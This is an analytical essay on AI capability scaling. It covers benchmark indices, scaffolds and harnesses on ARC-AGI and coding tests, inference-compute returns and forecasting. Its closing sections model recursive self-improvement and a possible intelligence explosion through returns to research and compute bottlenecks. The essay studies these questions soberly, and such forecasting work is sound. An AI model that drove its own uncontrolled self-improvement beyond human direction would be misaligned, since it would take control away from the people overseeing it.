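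### Fourteen points a year

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. It works rather like Elo, with test questions in place of opponents. Each benchmark has a difficulty, and a model's expected score follows an S-curve as its capability rises past that difficulty. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Like Elo, the index has no ceiling, so it can keep rising after models master older tests.

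As of early September 2026, Epoch reports that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. For models without such reasoning, it reports 6 points a year. The two rates are not cleanly comparable, because the second series runs from March 2023 to February 2025 and most of its rise came late. The best score without reasoning rose from 127.6 with GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. Progress may therefore have sped up before reasoning models could account for it, though the intervals around those scores are several points wide.

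Over those two years, developers changed the amount of training compute, the training text, the training methods and the time models spend on each answer, so a straight line against time doesn't show the return on any one of them. The line could stay straight if returns to compute were falling while spending rose faster, or if a new idea began to improve scores just as an older one stopped helping.

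Epoch's table includes something closer to a return curve, the Qwen2.5-Coder models that Alibaba released in six sizes in September 2024. If Alibaba trained them all on the same text, training compute rises in proportion to model size.

| Parameters, in billions | Index | 90% interval | Gain per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.3 | 63–99 | – |
| 1.5 | 102.4 | 88–111 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 107.2 | 94–115 | 4.9 |
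| 7 | 112.7 | 102–119 | 4.5 |
| 14 | 116.1 | 107–122 | 3.3 |
| 32 | 119.2 | 110–124 | 2.6 |

The gains appear to shrink, but the intervals are wide enough that the true pattern could be different. Enlarging a model without training it on more text is also not the best use of compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or about two doublings. At the rates in the last four rows, two doublings would add between 5 and 10 points. This calculation is crude because it applies results from small models to much larger ones, but it suggests that a good part of the 14 points a year came from something other than larger training runs.

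### Whether language models follow Sutton's lesson

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said it was an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. They use more and more computation, but he thought they could do so only up to the limits of the text on the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models would become another example of the lesson, as the approach that was overtaken.

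Go offers a precedent, since the network that imitated human players started ahead but fell behind within a day. Language models have so far kept improving, and their loss has shown no sign of levelling off above its irreducible part. But that improvement counts against Sutton only to the extent that it came from human text. Developers now also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, a form of learning from experience, often on problems whose answers a program can check.

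How far experience can replace human text probably depends on how easily the results can be graded. The rules of Go determine who won, and tests can check a coding model's program, but essays and translations have no comparable check. Saphra and colleagues point out that general methods need a measure of success to optimise, and that human judgments are an unreliable one. When people rank whole answers without clear guidance, they tend to reward fluency over factual accuracy, and a model trained on those rankings learns to do the same.

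## Scaffolds and longer reasoning around language models

People can improve a trained language model's results without changing its weights. They can write code around it that supplies tools and keeps track of its work, or let it use more inference compute on each problem. Both have raised test scores by tens of percentage points, though newer models have often matched those gains within months.

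### What a scaffold contains

A language model only takes in text (or images) and produces more text. To run a program or keep notes from one request to the next, it needs other code, which engineers call a scaffold or harness. A coding scaffold sends the model a description of a bug and instructions on how to work. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model's output marks the bug as fixed. When the text grows too long, the scaffold deletes the oldest part or replaces it with a summary. It may also run the project's tests and call the model again if they fail, or start several attempts and choose among them.

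An instruction such as "reproduce the bug before changing anything" is hand-built knowledge, like a rule in XCON, because a person wrote down a procedure for one kind of work. Code that summarises a long history is closer to a general method because it helps with any long task. Most scaffolds contain both.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an extreme case of a scaffold written for one task. The paper introduces the ARC Prize Foundation's set of small puzzle games, which come without instructions. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had recorded, but can't play any other game.

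### One model with two harnesses

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person. If a person completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level, up to a cap slightly above 1. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. A model that finished every level but took 26% more actions than the human baseline on each would score about 63%, so a middling score can come from extra actions as well as unsolved levels.

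In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on non-public games with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day. The figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and each cost covers the whole set of games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
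| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The Standard harness works the same way with every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories.

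OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why this matters. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the foundation's own tests of Astra are consistent with this result.

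The same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%, so the difference comes from the test conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW's own journalists, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement between the models was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The Standard score is better for comparing companies, and the Adapter score is closer to what a customer would get from OpenAI's own products. The Adapter lets the model reuse its earlier reasoning. Its description includes nothing about the games themselves, so its advantage doesn't come from hand-written strategy.

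More reasoning seems to make up for some of the lost memory, since the gap between the harnesses shrinks from 61.5 points with no reasoning to 35.9 at maximum effort. But the Adapter scores are all close to 100%, so any improvement under the Standard harness would have narrowed the gap. Maximum effort also cost the least under both harnesses, presumably because more reasoning before each move prevented enough wasted moves to offset its cost.

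The foundation hired researchers to build game-specific harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, and the foundation excludes them from its official leaderboard. However, the builders had used neither game, so the Duke harness did carry over to one new game. The example supports only the weaker conclusion that hand-built strategies transfer unreliably.

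### A purpose-built solver and the models that followed

The older ARC-AGI-2 test consists of static puzzles. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a scaffold that Land built alone, with AI assistance, over several months. On a hard task, models from three companies make 29 separate attempts, of which 8 treat the grids as text, 10 treat them as pictures and 11 treat the task as a programming problem. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning behind them. Each copy gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, and the two grids with the most points become the system's guesses.

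ARC Prize announced on 3 February 2026 that Land's system had scored 72.9%, the highest verified result at the time. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* followed days later with 84.6%, also verified. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) gives its cost, and *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives the figures for a cheaper Google model that soon followed.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
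|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Poetiq's scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 |

Deep Think scored almost 12 points more than Land's system at about a third of the cost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat Land's system, at a fortieth of the cost. Saying that his system led for only a few days is somewhat unfair to Land, who had submitted it on 15 December. The official test also disabled some of his tools and ran into failures of OpenAI's service, which raised the cost. In his own run on the public tasks, the system scored 76.1% at $19.69 per task.

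Google describes Deep Think as a specialised reasoning mode, so it may make many attempts internally, much as Land's system did. Gemini 3.1 Pro is better evidence that the models themselves had improved. Its predecessor had scored 31.1%, and on a separate group of tests the two models used about the same number of tokens.

Land also found that some hand-built knowledge made the system perform worse. He told the models to look for symmetry, or to identify the objects first and then the transformation, and the more detailed his instructions were, the worse the system did on the hardest tasks. He thinks the models spent effort following the instructions, and that their attempts became too similar. This fits Sutton's warning about built-in knowledge, though Land gives no scores for these trials. Other human choices helped. Writing the grids as comma-separated values worked about 10% better than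 poorer formats, and slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones.

### Elaborate and minimal coding scaffolds

Software engineering offers a more direct test of how much scaffold a model needs. SWE-agent gives a model a special editor and tools for navigating a program, while mini-SWE-agent gives it little more than a command line. *CodeClash* (2025) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro with both scaffolds in two programming contests, where models write programs that compete against each other. A model's best rank was the same with either scaffold in four of the six comparisons, and slightly better with SWE-agent in the other two. The models rarely used the extra search tools, perhaps because the programs were small, and the special editor sometimes hindered them.

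Those three models belong to roughly one generation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compiles published results across generations on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the bugs, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%, and mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8%, less than a point below the highest result.

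The change is only partly explained by the fact that a gap between two percentages tends to shrink as both approach 100. On the log-odds scale that underlies Elo, the spread still falls from about 143 points to 41. However, the compilation is not a controlled experiment. The older range covers six scaffolds and the newer one three, and a larger group will usually have a wider range even if the choice of scaffold matters equally in both.

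METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found little benefit from elaborate scaffolds. METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, compared two commercial coding products with its own default scaffolds. It resampled its results many times to see how often each product beat the default. Anthropic's Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the resamples with Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex did so in only 14.5% with GPT-5.

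Scaffolds still make a large difference on some tests. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored 58.0%, 74.7% or 81.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, depending on the harness. The highest and lowest scores differ by about 205 points on the log-odds scale. Opus 4.6 is also newer than any model in the SWE-bench comparison. The scores come from a public leaderboard, where teams may have tuned their harnesses to the test.

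*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests, as an intuition to be tested, that success rises with the complexity of the scaffold but gradually levels off. Vaughan (2026), in *Don't Blame the LLM*, describes the experiment that comes closest to measuring such a curve. Researchers kept the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of the scaffold Qwen Code CLI on 50 bugs. Success rates varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant upward trend. With only 50 bugs, chance could account for much of that variation, and the test could easily have missed a small improvement.

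### More attempts and longer reasoning

The simplest way to spend inference compute is to try again. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For a problem with *p* = 10%, the chance of solving it at least once is 10% with one attempt, 34% with four, 81% with sixteen and 97% with thirty-two. This chance follows an S-curve when plotted against doublings of the number of attempts. A test contains problems of very different difficulty, and their S-curves can add up to nearly a straight line. If the values of *p* are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 in 1,000 and 1, each doubling solves roughly another 10% of the problems, because a problem typically takes about 1/*p* attempts. Returns are then log-linear for about ten doublings and flatten once few problems remain.

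These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but someone or something still has to identify the right one. In programming, tests can often do this. On ARC-AGI-2 the solver has no such check, and Land's public run of 167 test grids shows how much the choice of answer matters.

| How the system chooses its two guesses | Grids solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The two most common answers | 120 | 72% |
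| Judges choose among the attempts | 127 | 76% |
| Judges may also combine attempts | 128 | 77% |
| Perfect choice among the attempts | 144 | 86% |

The judges accounted for 13% of the cost. Voting had missed 24 grids for which at least one attempt was correct, and the judges recovered 7 of them by choosing among the attempts. They solved one more grid, for which every attempt was wrong, by combining parts of several attempts. In one case, twelve attempts agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and only one attempt was right. The judges used one of their guesses on the right answer.

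More attempts can make voting less accurate. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong one 40% of the time, a vote among hundreds of attempts will almost always choose that wrong answer. Extra simulations misled the Go program MoGo in a similar way.

Land did not test 15 or 50 attempts, partly because each full run cost about $2,400, so his results don't show how performance changes with the number of attempts. He found that most of the money went on the hardest tasks. The system stopped early on 37 grids, where the first eight attempts largely agreed, and solved 36 of them. It made all 29 attempts on the other 130 and solved 92.

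A model can also spend inference compute on a single, longer chain of reasoning, but the return depends heavily on which two settings are compared. On ARC-AGI-2, raising GPT-5.2 from high to extra-high effort increased its score from 43.3% to 52.9% and its cost from $1.39 to $1.90 per task, or about 21 points per doubling of cost. Moving from there to GPT-5.2 Pro at high effort cost eight times as much and added 1.3 points, less than two tasks out of 120. But raising the Pro version from medium to high effort added 15.7 points for less than twice the cost.

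ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically approach a limit as models reason for longer. Fogelson and colleagues class inference scaling among the bounded measures, which have a ceiling, so improvement must end.

### Ord's argument about costs

Toby Ord objects in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that when performance rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, costs are growing exponentially. OpenAI's o3 is an example. On ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, a preview version scored 75% for $200 per task and 88% for over $1,000, according to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Vahdati and colleagues put o3's cost at $4,500, presumably for the second run. If so, the second run cost about 22 times as much as the first and scored 13 points higher, a gain of about 3 points per doubling of cost.

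Ord's argument applies to spending more on one model, not to the arrival of a better one. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1, at $0.49 per task, about a 400th of o3's cost. Falling hardware prices can't explain a drop that large in about a year. By February 2026 Opus 4.6 had reached 93.0% at $1.88 per task.

Vahdati and colleagues similarly compare o3 with GPT-5.2 Pro and find a 390-fold drop in cost, which they attribute largely to fewer parallel attempts. In one respect this supports Ord, since much of o3's cost came from repeated attempts that a better model didn't need. Extra training can replace some inference compute in this way, as Jones measured in Hex.

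Spending doesn't necessarily fall when old problems become cheaper to solve, because people move on to harder ones. If the non-public ARC-AGI-3 set still has the 55 games it had in March, Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

### How long a scaffold's advantage lasts

Some developers regard scaffolds as a way to get next year's performance early, and the ARC results support this view. Land's lead disappeared quickly. The same forum post reports that Gemini 3 Pro and an earlier Deep Think had already far outscored two agents built for ARC-AGI-2 in November 2025. Specialised systems soon lost their lead among low-cost systems too. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize reported that its competition winner had scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.20 per task. By early February, Gemini 3 Flash, a small general model, had scored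 33.6% for $0.23, though on a different set of tasks.

Model makers also build ideas from scaffolds into their models. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. It began as an outside technique applied to GPT-3, and OpenAI later developed it internally and sold it as part of o1. In such cases, the new model catches up with the older scaffolded one partly because it includes what was useful in the scaffold.

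The case that scaffolds will keep helping as models improve rests on applying the same scaffold to a newer model. Poetiq's scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31.1% to 54.0%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq then used the scaffold with GPT-5.2, without adapting it, and reached 75%, compared with 52.9% for GPT-5.2 alone. On the log-odds scale, the scaffold added about 166 points to the first model and 171 to the second. Poetiq measured the 75% itself, and not on the official set used for the other three scores, so the true second gain may be smaller. Land expects his own method to keep helping stronger models, but by less each time.

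*ReCreate* (2026) also argues that the choice of scaffold still matters. One model solved 147 bugs with the best of five scaffolds and 184 with at least one of them. The paper counts the other 37 as fixable with a better scaffold. That probably overstates the scaffold's effect, because five runs with a single scaffold would also solve more bugs in total than any one run. A fair test would compare five scaffolds with five repeats of the best one.

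An old model with a clever scaffold rarely stays ahead of a good new model, but a new model often does better with a scaffold than without one. Detailed instructions for solving a task seem to lose their value fastest, and Land's instructions did harm from the start. Memory, a place to run code and a reliable way to check answers will probably remain useful, since a model can't provide them through reasoning alone.

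Models can also write some of the task-specific parts themselves. In a separate ARC-AGI-3 test, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. People supplied the general tools, and Astra worked out the game-specific knowledge while it played, which took more inference compute.

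## What the curves imply for forecasts of AI capability

Suppose each doubling of compute adds *k* points to a system's performance and developers double their compute *n* times a year. Performance then rises by *kn* points a year. This rise is steady even though compute grows exponentially, and if compute doubles half as often, the yearly gain is half as large. Forecasting from a log-linear curve therefore also requires a forecast of compute growth.

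*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, collects figures for a rough calculation. Each doubling of training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Together, these trends equal about 3.75 doublings a year, or 17 index points. Epoch has observed a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024. If training compute stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, the gain would be 7 points a year. That may be too high, because some improvements in method help mainly at larger scales.

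### Fixed budgets and growing budgets

Fogelson and colleagues ask whether a developer with a fixed budget can keep up with one whose spending grows exponentially. The fixed budget also buys more each year, because chips get cheaper and methods improve. Suppose its effective compute, which counts both kinds of improvement, grows as $a^tC_0$, while the bigger spender's grows as $b^tC_0$, with $b > a > 1$. Performance $P(C)$ is any smooth measure that never falls as compute rises. The gap between the two developers closes in the long run if

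$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^tC_0) - P(a^tC_0)\right] = 0.$$

The first theorem is that the gap always closes if the measure has an upper bound. Both developers keep improving and neither can pass the bound, so both approach the same value.

Their second theorem covers measures without an upper bound. The gap closes if and only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

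$$\lim_{C\to\infty}\frac{P(C)}{\log\log C} = 0.$$

The theorem also requires the slope of *P* against log log *C* to eventually either only rise or only fall. The logarithms of the two amounts of compute are $t\log b + \log C_0$ and $t\log a + \log C_0$, and their ratio approaches $\log b/\log a$. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a difference that approaches a constant. If a measure grows exactly as log log *C*, the gap therefore approaches a fixed size and never closes. Such growth is extremely slow, since going from a thousand units of compute to a million raises the measure as much as going from a million to a trillion. Elo ratings with log-linear returns grow much faster, so the gap in Elo widens forever.

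In the following invented example, the fixed budget yields two doublings of effective compute a year and the growing budget yields four. Each doubling adds 100 Elo points, and both programs start 400 points below a fixed opponent.

| Year | Score, fixed budget | Score, growing budget | Gap in percentage points | Gap in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 24% | 50% | 26 | 200 |
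| 2 | 50% | 91% | 41 | 400 |
| 3 | 76% | 99% | 23 | 600 |
| 4 | 91% | 99.9% | 9 | 800 |
| 5 | 97% | 99.99% | 3 | 1,000 |

The developer with the fixed budget catches up with its rival's score, but takes longer and longer to match each level the rival reaches. It reaches 91% two years after the rival and 99% three years after. The gap in score closes only because the rival is already near the maximum.

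The argument assumes that all developers share improvements in hardware and methods. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that a leading company may keep its methods secret. The theorems still hold if some improvements continue to spread, but they don't establish how long other developers would take to close the gap with the leader, and the gap can grow for years first.

Small gaps can also have large consequences. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader wins it however small its lead. Gwern similarly argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that diminishing returns to computing don't imply weak AI, partly because a small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionate rewards.

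The choice of measure also affects policy. If a dangerous task requires only a fixed level of skill, such as reliably reproducing a known software vulnerability, export controls on chips can only delay a rival. They could preserve a lead, though, in an ability that has no upper limit.

### One system measured two ways

METR's time horizon has no upper bound in principle. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes skilled people, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues explain its growth with the formula for all-or-nothing answers, in which *n* steps with an error rate of *e* all succeed with probability $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to one half gives

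$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{0.69}{e}.$$

Cutting the per-step error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the horizon from 69 steps to about 690. The success rate on 69-step tasks rises from 50% to 93%, which leaves at most 7 points for all later improvements. The difference between an expensive model and a cheap one will therefore eventually be small for an engineer who checks the work every 69 steps, but it will persist for one who wants the longest possible unsupervised job.

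METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an estimate of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This limit comes from the tasks rather than the measure itself, so a flat curve above 16 hours would reveal little about the models.

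The formula explains why horizons can grow exponentially, but not why they have grown so fast. If errors per step fell in proportion to a language model's reducible loss, halving them would require about 90 times as much compute. At the growth rates above, that increase would take about 21 months rather than three. Errors on these tasks must have fallen much faster than loss, or models must have learned to correct their own mistakes. A forecast based on loss alone would have greatly underestimated this growth.

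### Chess in the debate about self-improving AI

These calculations assume that improvements in method come from outside the system. But if AI systems do AI research, better systems could speed up the work that improves them. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as a question about returns on reinvestment. He compared it to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron leads to an average of *k* new ones. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

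One of the positions he set out, without endorsing it, assumes logarithmic returns. An AI that invests *w* units of work in improving itself gains log(*w*). If it reinvests the gain, it gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With 1,000 units and logarithms to base 2, the sequence starts at 9.97, rises to 9.98 and then barely changes, so self-improvement stalls.

A 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy used chess to make this argument. Computers' Elo ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms grew exponentially. The post argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, which is barely faster than linear growth. It presented this as a plausible reason to doubt Good's "unquestionably", and conceded that nobody can know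 for sure.

That conclusion depends on using Elo as the unit. Suppose a machine's rate of improvement instead follows Bradley-Terry strength, which grows as a power of compute. Its intelligence *x* then follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^{\alpha}.$$

A program that gains 100 Elo per doubling has an α of about 0.83, which makes *x* grow roughly as the sixth power of time. Above about 120 Elo per doubling, α exceeds 1 and *x* becomes infinite in finite time. The same kind of chess record can therefore support a forecast of either a fizzle or an explosion, and chess provides no reason to measure skill at designing machines in either unit.

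Yudkowsky expected *k* to be well above 1. His main evidence was human evolution, which didn't take ten times as long for each successive improvement in the brain. But there is no measured scale for those improvements, so the shape of that curve is even less certain than that of the chess curve. He also expected an AI to improve its software before building chip factories, because quick returns compound. A gain of 0.1% an hour, reinvested for a year, multiplies the original investment by about 6,300.

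Yudkowsky argued that software matters because modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer usually beat ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one. He wrote that this is definitely true in chess, even though chess programmers put in far less effort than Intel. The swap experiments broadly support him, since better programming contributed more to Stockfish's progress than faster processors did. An AI could use such gains immediately on existing machines, which is the hardware overhang Hippke described. But the experiments measure what human programmers achieved, so they don't show whether improvements made by a program would make the next ones easier to find.

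The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky's approach in a debate that began in late 2008 and was later collected in a book. Hanson preferred to extrapolate from well-measured trends and distrusted new abstractions that had not proved useful on familiar problems. He modelled an economy that could copy human minds as software and predicted that it would double in size every one to twelve months. Yudkowsky replied that focusing on copying leaves out faster, larger and better-designed minds, which he thought would matter more than additional minds.

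Responding to a draft of Yudkowsky's paper, Hanson said he doesn't consider a factor negligible just because he leaves it out of a model, and that models usually have to leave out important factors. Yudkowsky accepted this in general but thought these omissions made Hanson's forecasts predictably too low. Hanson's caution about the size of the effect seems justified, since Yudkowsky admitted he lacked the data for quantitative predictions. But Yudkowsky is right that a trend produced by human researchers may not continue once machines do the research.

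### Returns to research effort

Economists can make the question more precise. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho use a standard model in which a program's efficiency *A* grows at the rate

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta}I^{\lambda}.$$

*I* is the research input, λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as the program improves. The return to research effort is *r* = λ/β.

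Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling their efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many of them. *I* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is greater than 1.

The Stockfish estimate of 0.825 comes from 255 measurements of the program's strength between 2013 and 2024. The researchers converted Elo into compute savings, counting about 99 Elo as one doubling, and measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest. They chose the parameters that made the observed history most likely, in a model that allowed for sudden jumps such as the one from the neural network in 2020. The best fit was 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. Under the all-AI assumption, each tenfold improvement in efficiency would slow the growth rate by about 18%.

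The standard error is 0.15, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.1 and includes the threshold. The choice of method affects the estimate more than sampling error does. Simply dividing the 55% yearly growth in efficiency by the 23% growth in tests gives 2.4, almost three times as high.

Converting from Elo adds further uncertainty, because *r* is inversely proportional to the Elo value of a doubling. If a doubling were worth less than about 82 Elo and the measured software gains stayed the same, *r* would exceed 1. Stockfish 3 gained 63 Elo per doubling in Hippke's test, which would put *r* at 1.3. That figure isn't a corrected estimate, because different test conditions would also change the measured software gains, but it shows that the Stockfish data can't establish whether *r* for chess is above or below 1.

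Estimates for other software are higher but often less well supported. The median for SAT solvers is 3.5, but it depends on an assumed doubling of efficiency every two years. Erdil and colleagues inferred that rate from a statement by Fichte and colleagues that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also concludes that AI software probably improves faster than the number of researchers grows, which in its model is enough for acceleration. But researchers gained far more compute for experiments over the same period. If that compute produced part of the progress, extra researchers alone would achieve less.

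### Whether researchers can replace compute

More researchers could make up for limited compute by choosing experiments more carefully or by learning more from small ones. But if only tests at nearly full scale can reliably show whether new ideas work, a larger research staff would have to wait for compute.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms shift from labour to compute when compute becomes relatively cheaper. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and an explosion requires only that *r* exceed 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits total research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

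If labour and compute have equal weight in their formula and compute stays fixed, a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers doubles research effort when σ is 0.5, raises it about 32-fold when σ is 1, and raises it about 330-fold when σ is 2.58.

One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In the simpler version of its model, σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. In the other version, which counts how many experiments a firm can run at nearly the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

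The data don't show which of these versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate series for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm and year. This holds constant the number of possible frontier experiments, which is the input that matters in the second version. They warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

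Later papers treat the question as open. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier models grow, but that it is unclear whether they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better technology increases the AI research done per unit of compute and reduces the number of tasks only humans can do. It deliberately omits experimental compute, so its results can't show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion.

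Stockfish is an example of a compute bottleneck, because testing one small change could take a single computer 71 days. A thousand more programmers could have proposed more changes, but without more machines they would have had to wait for results. Better judgement about which changes to test would also have helped, but the example doesn't show by how much.

### Feedback in current AI development

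Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or compute. In their model it can if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- **Return to research:** the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They put this at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- **Effect of efficiency on capability:** about 6.5 points on the Epoch index each time efficiency grows 2.7-fold.
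- **Effect of capability on research:** the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point.

The third quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. They estimate its actual value from two figures. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic engineers surveyed for a 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would require roughly a tenfold gain. They conclude that the feedback is probably too weak at present but is strengthening.

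They acknowledge that the calculation is rough. It combines a survey from one model's report with another model's index score, and they consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. The threshold also depends on the assumed return to research.

| Return to research | Basis | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.825 | Stockfish | 19% |
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
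| 1.2 to 1.9 | Three areas of AI research | 13% to 8% |
| 2.1 | Efficiency growing tenfold a year, research effort threefold | 7% |

The tenfold growth rate in the last row comes from another estimate they cite. At that rate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But respondents to a METR survey of technical workers reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

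An average can also hide a recent change. If the fourfold gain came entirely over the last 8 points, the recent rate would be about 17% per point, above the 15% threshold. The current estimate is therefore reasonable evidence that feedback had not been strong enough on average since early 2025, but weak evidence about the next few years.

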